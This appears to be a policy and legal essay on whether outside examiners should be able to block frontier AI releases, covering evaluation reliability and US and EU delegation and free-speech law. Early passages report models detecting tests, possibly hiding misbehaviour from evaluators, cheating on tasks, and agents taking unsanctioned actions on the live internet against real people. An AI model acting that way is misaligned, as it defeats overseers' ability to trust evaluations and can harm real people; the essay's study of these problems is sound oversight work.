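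An examiner could discard every trial in which the model mentions a test. If that removed 50.6 percent of 300 clean trials, 148 would remain and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 1 percent to 2 percent. But the examiner can't discard trials in which the model noticed the test without mentioning it. More trials don't solve this problem, because a model that behaves well only when tested could produce a million clean results.

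Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The model may attack a target because it has correctly worked out that the target is simulated. AISI considered this the main limitation of its supply-chain results, but it also had reason to worry about underestimating the danger. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its report on an incident in July 2026, when agents in two of its cyber challenges took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts. Some of the actions targeted real people, and AISI couldn't tell how far the model had understood that they were real.

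Realistic tests are hard to build partly because models are good at identifying their environment. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name.

METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect anything worse. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thought that determining whether such a model had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outsiders don't get in a traditional test before release.

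### Whether weak evidence justifies waiting

Opponents of a veto can cite METR's three scores. Reasonable examiners could disagree about how to treat cheating, and an official who chose a rule after seeing the scores could block one company and clear another on the same evidence. A court would struggle to correct this because each rule is defensible. Opponents can therefore argue that weak measurement makes a veto arbitrary, and that the developer should be free to release until someone can demonstrate a danger.

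Supporters can cite the same scores. If an experienced evaluator can't tell whether a model can do 11 or 270 hours of skilled work by itself, nobody knows what people will be able to do with it after launch. The developer built the model, controls access to it and profits from the release, so supporters think it should be responsible for finding out. If it could launch while the evidence was poor, it would have little reason to help outsiders produce better evidence.

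OpenAI has partly accepted this reasoning for its own models. In August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI hadn't yet established that Astra had them, but it slowed the release to add safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). As a precaution, it also treats Astra as highly capable in biology, although further laboratory studies might change that assessment. These decisions support acting before the evidence is complete, but OpenAI used the delay to add protections, not to wait for an examiner to become certain.

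More time doesn't always produce better evidence, which is the stronger objection to a general rule in favour of waiting. Further work changed CAISI's view of ChatGPT Agent, but another month with the same tasks probably wouldn't have given METR a robust score for Sol, because METR needed harder tasks and a settled way to handle cheating. Waiting is easiest to defend when the examiner can name an unfinished test, explain how its result would affect the decision and estimate how long the test will take.

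### Measurements that could settle the dispute

Before any legislature gives examiners a veto, they could test, for example, how much their verdicts depend on the access they have. Two teams would examine the same model for 30 days, one through the ordinary customer interface and the other with the model's raw reasoning, a version without safeguards and help from the developer's technical staff. If both teams usually reached the same verdict, there would be little reason to delay a release to give an examiner fuller access. If the team with more access often found dangers the other missed, a law could make that level of access the minimum.

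Examiners also need to set their thresholds in advance. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a score above 80 percent counts as a sign of dangerous ability. Astra scored 63 percent, or 90 percent if every refusal counts as a correct answer. OpenAI used the higher figure because a refusal can hide what a model knows, and had done so in earlier system cards. An examiner without an established rule could have chosen either figure. Before receiving a model, examiners should publish the pass mark, the number of runs, and how they will treat refusals and cheating, withholding only details that would help the developer train for the test.

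Some of those pass marks will be rough. OpenAI has three new tests of whether a model could help experts create novel biological threats. It based their thresholds partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it repeatedly describes setting them as difficult. Even a rough threshold leaves less room for favouritism than a judgment made after the results are in, if it applies to every developer. But it will need regular revision, because OpenAI thinks two of its four tests of laboratory troubleshooting may already be so easy that they can't distinguish between new models.

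The most direct way to check whether an examiner's decisions are arbitrary is to have a second examiner judge the same models. Suppose two teams independently judge 20 models, and each blocks one in five. If they chose which models to block at random, they would still agree on 68 percent of models on average, mostly because both would clear the same ones. They would agree on 18 or more of the 20 by chance only about 2 percent of the time. The teams could start with models already on the market to avoid delaying any launch.

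The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release in 2024, and assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in 2026. Joint work saves effort, but two teams that share methods and discuss their results can make the same mistake. For a fair comparison of their verdicts, each institute would have to record its own before seeing the other's.

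### Staff, clearances and dependence on developers

A second examination needs a second group of qualified people, and they are scarce. AISI had only just passed 30 technical researchers in May 2024. Even with about eight times CAISI's budget, it needed five months, an American security company and help from the National Cyber Security Centre to prepare Zero Energy. AISI has released software that saves computing power by concentrating test runs where the results are still uncertain, but people still have to write realistic tests and read what the model did.

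Examiners must also be able to contain the models they receive. The July incident occurred at a well-funded state institute during a routine evaluation. AISI later announced security improvements and acknowledged that more work remained. A law that required developers to hand over their most capable models without safeguards would increase the harm such a failure could cause.

Security clearances make it harder for a second examiner to repeat a test independently. A private evaluator can repeat a test that uses public software flaws, but it needs cleared staff to repeat one that draws on secret knowledge of weapons programs. The second examiner for such a test would probably have to be another part of the government or a close ally's institute, and neither would be fully independent of the first examiner.

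Private evaluators are independent of the government but may depend on developers. Apollo was working under a contract with Anthropic when it advised against deploying Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic published the advice. This is good evidence that a paid evaluator can deliver an unwelcome finding, but it doesn't show how often that happens, because the public usually wouldn't hear about advice that a developer suppressed.

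METR examined Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR wrote that this review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In 2025, METR had used unredacted internal documents to review an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. It also asked Anthropic to confirm some key assumptions, but it had to take the answers on trust and couldn't publish them, so readers had to rely on METR's account.

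A state institute doesn't need payment from the developer, but without a legal right of access it can test only what the developer supplies. During AISI's work on Astra, up to 80 percent of the model's reasoning summaries were missing from long cyber runs. Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5. If either examiner had been able to withhold release, it could have kept its review open until OpenAI supplied the missing material.

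## Whether the law could let an outside body refuse a release

Apollo is a private company and UK AISI is part of the British state, so different legal limits would apply if a legislature let them keep a model off the market. The US Constitution restricts the power Congress can give to private parties, and its protection of free speech might also restrict release permits, even those issued by a government agency. EU law limits how much discretion lawmakers can give an expert body, whether private or public.

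### When private parties bind others

The leading American case on giving regulatory power to private parties is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). It concerned a 1935 law that taxed coal at 15 percent but refunded nine-tenths of the tax to producers that accepted an industry code. The companies that mined more than two-thirds of the country's coal could agree on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners, and every other producer under the code had to follow the agreement. Similar majorities could set minimum wages in each district. The U.S. Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave private parties power over businesses whose interests might conflict with their own.

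An AI law that let a consortium of developers refuse each other's releases would have the same defect. An evaluator that only sells testing is in a better position, since it doesn't compete with the companies it judges. But *Carter* also relied on *Seattle Title Trust v. Roberge* (1928), which didn't involve competitors. A trustee wanted to build a larger home for elderly poor people, and a city ordinance required the consent of the owners of two-thirds of the property within 400 feet. The Court struck down the requirement because the neighbours could refuse for any reason or none. An evaluator that could withhold a certificate until it felt satisfied would have much the same freedom.

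A legislature could try to rely on *Cusack v. Chicago* (1917) instead. Chicago had banned billboards on residential blocks unless most of the property owners consented, and the Court upheld the rule because the city had imposed the ban and the neighbours could only lift it. An AI law could likewise ban the release of frontier models and let a private certificate lift the ban. The distinction is weak, since in both cities nobody could build without the neighbours' consent. The Court later explained that billboards were likely to be a nuisance, while a home for the elderly was not. That reasoning would support a ban on models known to be dangerous more than a ban on models not yet fully tested.

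After *Carter*, Congress let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this version in 1940.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) applied the same distinction to a modern private body. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Each quarter, a private nonprofit estimates how much the fund will need, and the FCC uses the estimate to set the payments. The Court held by six votes to three that this was lawful because the FCC makes the decisions and the nonprofit only advises it.

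The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the estimates. The Court answered that it didn't matter how often the agency changed the estimates, as long as they couldn't take effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". Under an AI law, the Commerce Department could therefore accept a private evaluator's recommendations to refuse a release almost every time, as long as the department was free to reject them.

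It is less clear what happens if the department doesn't respond. Under the FCC's rules, a payment rate counts as approved if the agency does nothing for 14 days after publishing it. The Court accepted this rule because the FCC had already reviewed the estimates and set the rate before the 14 days began. If an AI law made a private refusal official whenever Commerce missed a deadline, the refusal could take effect before any official had read it.

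Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would be more permissive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), she doubted that the limit on private delegation is an independent doctrine. No other justice joined her on this, so Congress couldn't safely rely on her view when drafting a law.

### Review before or after a private decision

The outcome of *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) depended on the timing of official review. FINRA is a private corporation that regulates American stockbrokers, and a brokerage it expels can't carry on most of its business. FINRA accused a brokerage called Alpine of violating an earlier order and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could review an expulsion, but only after it took effect, so Alpine might have gone out of business before the SEC reached a decision.

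The federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision. According to the law firm Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024), the court thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that FINRA can't "unilaterally expel a member" without that review. The ruling was preliminary, and the court let FINRA's disciplinary proceeding continue. It suggests that a private evaluator could investigate a developer and recommend refusing a release, but that a refusal would be legally vulnerable if it took effect before an agency had considered it.

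Two other appeals courts disagree about how much official review is enough. Congress gave a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the power to write and enforce rules for horse racing under FTC supervision. In December 2025 the Sixth Circuit rejected a claim that the law was invalid on its face. The FTC can "abrogate, add to, & modify" the rules, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

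In June, the Fifth Circuit (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about enforcement. The Racing Biz's *Fifth Circuit strikes down HISA* reports that the Authority can issue subpoenas, conduct searches and levy fines, and that the court found the FTC became involved only after the Authority had acted. *5th Circuit Court of Appeals Strikes Down HISA for Third Time* (2026), from the National HBPA, the horsemen's association that brought the case, quotes the court as holding that such "back-end review" doesn't make the Authority subordinate.

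FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) expected the dispute to return to the Supreme Court, which doesn't seem to have settled it as of early December. Until it does, an AI law that gave a private evaluator binding powers might survive in Ohio or Michigan (Sixth Circuit) and fail in Texas (Fifth Circuit).

### A private report and an official decision

American law already uses private laboratories to keep products off the market. The FCC may by law use private bodies to test and certify equipment, and most phones and other radio devices need a certificate from one before anyone can sell them. The FCC sets the technical limits and can set aside a certificate. This arrangement probably raises few constitutional doubts because the laboratory measures a device against a published number. An evaluator of biological risk would have to use far more judgment.

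For AI, the legally safer design is for the private evaluator to report and an agency to decide. Suppose an evaluator reports on day 30 that half the tests on the hypothetical model Heron, including those on biological weapons, are unfinished. If the evaluator's refusal took effect at once, the developer could compare itself to Alpine, though its case would be weaker because a few weeks' delay wouldn't put it out of business. Congress could avoid the comparison by having the statute itself ban release until 15 days after the evaluator's report. Commerce would decide by day 45 whether to clear the model or require the missing tests.

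Congress would still need a rule for what happens on day 46 if Commerce hasn't answered. Letting the developer release Heron would be the safest choice under the private delegation cases, but a busy or unwilling department could then defeat the evaluator's recommendation by ignoring it. Congress could instead require Commerce's approval for every release. The ban on unapproved releases would then come from Congress, and the evaluator's recommendation would not become an order if Commerce failed to answer.

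Under this design, the evaluator controls its findings, but Commerce decides whether the model can be released. Commerce could clear a model to please a president, or refuse one to punish a company the president dislikes. Congress could make this harder by requiring that the evaluator send its report to the department and the developer at the same time, that its recommendation be published, and that officials explain in writing why they rejected it. A court reviewing the decision could then compare the evaluator's evidence with the officials' reasons. Congress might also let officials presume that the report is correct unless someone shows otherwise. Radio equipment law similarly lets the FCC treat a private certificate as initial proof that a device complies.

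The evaluator might also need to accept some government control. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court noted that the FCC appoints the nonprofit's directors, approves its budget and can give it instructions. An evaluator under that much control would be independent of developers but not of the government. Such close control may be unnecessary, however. In 1940, the Court approved boards made up largely of coal producers because the commission decided whether to accept the prices they proposed.

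### A government examiner

A government examiner avoids the problem of private delegation, but Congress must still give it an "intelligible principle", meaning a policy to follow and limits on its power. Courts rarely strike down a law for lacking one. The Supreme Court requires more guidance when a power affects the whole economy, and a power over frontier models might come close to that scope.

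*Consumers' Research* offers some help with a law about insufficient evidence. Congress had told the FCC to collect "sufficient" money for its subsidy programs. The Court read this as both a minimum and a maximum, because money beyond what the programs needed would be excessive, and rejected the challengers' argument that it set only a minimum. The Court also found that the statute established what the money had to be sufficient for. A law that let an agency demand "sufficient evidence of safety" would leave open what the evidence had to show. If the law instead demanded sufficient evidence that a model can't give an untrained person substantial help with a biological weapon, a developer who had already run ten tests could argue in court that an eleventh was more than sufficient.

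The examiner's place in the government also affects whether it could refuse a release. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a superior appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate must be able to overrule the decisions of patent judges appointed by the Commerce Secretary. If the Secretary appointed CAISI's director, the director could refuse a release only if a Senate-confirmed official could reverse the decision. Congress could instead put a Senate-confirmed official in charge of the examiner. Protecting that official from dismissal by the president would be legally risky, since Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in *Consumers' Research* that giving power to independent agencies raises substantial constitutional questions.

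### The argument that a permit is censorship

The First Amendment is a harder problem for a government examiner. American courts strongly distrust prior restraints, which are official orders or licensing rules that block speech before it happens. A developer could argue that publishing a model, or letting it answer questions, is speech, and that requiring a permit for release is therefore a prior restraint.

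Its best-known precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley and wanted to publish its source code. The government treated the code as a controlled export, first under its weapons rules and later under the Export Administration Regulations, which Commerce also invoked against Fable 5. A federal appeals court in California held, by two votes to one, that the source code was expression because cryptographers use it to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The court found the licensing rules invalid because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final answer and did not let applicants challenge a refusal in court.

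*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges, and the government loosened the rules before those judges reached a decision. The original opinion also covered only source code that people can read. A frontier model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody learns an idea by reading them. But researchers do study and adapt weights, so a developer that publishes them for scientists has a better argument than one that sends them only to a customer's server.

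If a court treated a release permit as censorship, the government would probably have to provide the safeguards required by *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's board of censors, and a court convicted him even though the state conceded that the film would have passed. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a censor must carry the burden of proof and must, within a short fixed period, either grant the licence or ask a court to stop the film. The court must then decide promptly.

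These safeguards would leave little room to refuse a release solely because evidence is missing. On day 31, with the biological tests on Heron unfinished, the agency would have to go to court and prove that the government may suppress the model, and the unfinished tests would not help it do that. A bill that leaves it to a judge to order a release blocked, as Anthropic proposes, fits *Freedman* much better than one that makes the developer wait for an agency's approval.

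The time limits could also be tight. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Court gave customs officers 14 days to start a court case over imported obscene pictures and the court 60 days to finish it. The American AI Security Act would allow up to 60 days for the NSA's review alone. The government could reply that examining a frontier model takes much longer than reviewing photographs.

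### The argument that a model is a product

Supporters of a permit reply that a hosted model is a service with effects in the world, even though it works partly through words. They argue that a developer provides a tool when it gives customers an agent that can break into networks. Congress can require safety tests for airliner flight software, even though people wrote the code.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. A federal appeals court in New York agreed that computer code can express ideas but upheld an order against posting the program, because the law was aimed at what the program did. By the same reasoning, an examiner could refuse to clear a model that carries out cyberattacks without objecting to any idea it expresses.

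This is harder for biological weapons, because the danger may lie in the model's explanations, and a test of whether an answer would help someone grow a pathogen examines the answer's content. The government could still cite precedents such as a 1979 case in which a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The judge had the article and could assess its danger, whereas an agency that hasn't finished its tests might not know whether the model's answers contain anything dangerous. The First Amendment may therefore make it hardest to delay a release to gather evidence about biological weapons, even though a biological attack would be the most difficult kind to undo.

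A May 2025 ruling gives some support to the product argument. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes a chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son had long conversations with its characters and then killed himself. Judge Anne Conway, in a federal trial court in Florida, declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, and let product liability claims proceed. She also accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court considered the question. The case concerned liability for harm after release, so it offers little guidance on whether the law can require official permission before release.

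The Supreme Court's ruling in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) may help the government more. Congress had barred American companies from distributing or hosting the TikTok app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that this affected free speech but upheld the law because Congress was worried about China collecting Americans' data, not about the content of the videos. A permit law meant to prevent cyberattacks could have a similar justification. But Congress itself made the decision about TikTok, while a permit law would leave each decision to an official.

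Scholars disagree too. In *Speech Certainty* (2025), Austin and Levy argue that people speak only when they know what they are saying, and that a company doesn't know this when its machine-learning system produces an answer. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Volokh, Lemley and Henderson argue that the law should protect AI outputs largely because people have a right to receive information and to use AI to create their own speech. This second argument doesn't depend on the model or its developer being the speaker, so showing that the developer couldn't predict an answer doesn't refute it.

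No appeals court seems to have decided whether the First Amendment protects the outputs or weights of a general-purpose model. The answer could determine who has the burden of proof on day 31 and what they have to prove.

| How a court classifies the permit | What the law would need | Heron on day 31, with the biological tests unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship based on content | A fast decision, with the government going to court and carrying the burden of proof | The developer can release unless the government has gone to court |
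| A permit that affects speech but ignores its content | Clear standards, access to a court and probably a deadline | The agency could probably insist on tests listed in the law |
| Regulation of a product or service | A reasonable basis and fair procedures | The agency could refuse until the developer shows that Heron is safe enough |

A cautious legislature could write a law to fit the second row. The law would list the required tests, limit them to a few catastrophic dangers, set a short deadline and guarantee a fast appeal. It would have a fair chance of being upheld even if a court decided that a release involves speech, unless the court also treated the biological tests as a judgment about content.

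### What EU law lets an expert body decide

The EU's limits on delegation also come from a case about coal and steel regulation. In the 1950s the High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill. In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), the Court of Justice annulled the decision enforcing payment. The court held that an institution can delegate only "clearly defined executive powers", which a court can check against objective criteria. It held that an institution can't delegate wide discretion to make policy, because that would transfer responsibility to a body the treaties had not given it to.

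Under a strict reading of *Meroni*, the EU could let an outside body check whether a developer had completed 20 specified tests, but could not let it decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks.

The Court relaxed the doctrine in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014). The case concerned an EU regulation that let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an expert agency, ban short selling in an emergency. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Britain argued that the regulation gave ESMA too much discretion. The Court upheld the power because ESMA could act only if a threat to markets or financial stability had cross-border effects and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. ESMA also had to consult other bodies and review each ban at least every three months, and anyone affected could go to court.

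Under the ruling, an EU expert body can exercise some judgment if the law limits it closely enough, since ESMA had to judge whether markets were under threat. But ESMA is a public agency that EU lawmakers created, so the ruling gives much less support for granting a private company the same power, even though notified bodies can refuse certificates for some products under detailed rules.

The Court still applies the limit to broader choices. In *Commission v SRB* (2024), a case about the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular, it held that an expert board's rescue plan became binding only once the Commission had endorsed the plan's discretionary parts.

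Existing EU agencies illustrate both possibilities. The European Medicines Agency assesses a new drug, but the Commission decides whether to authorise it and normally follows the agency's advice. The EU's aviation safety agency issues type certificates for aircraft itself, applying detailed technical requirements. If the law required ten biological tests before release and the developer hadn't completed them, a new AI agency could probably refuse on its own to clear Heron. If the tests were complete but the results were ambiguous, and someone had to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, it would be legally safer for the agency to advise and the Commission to decide.
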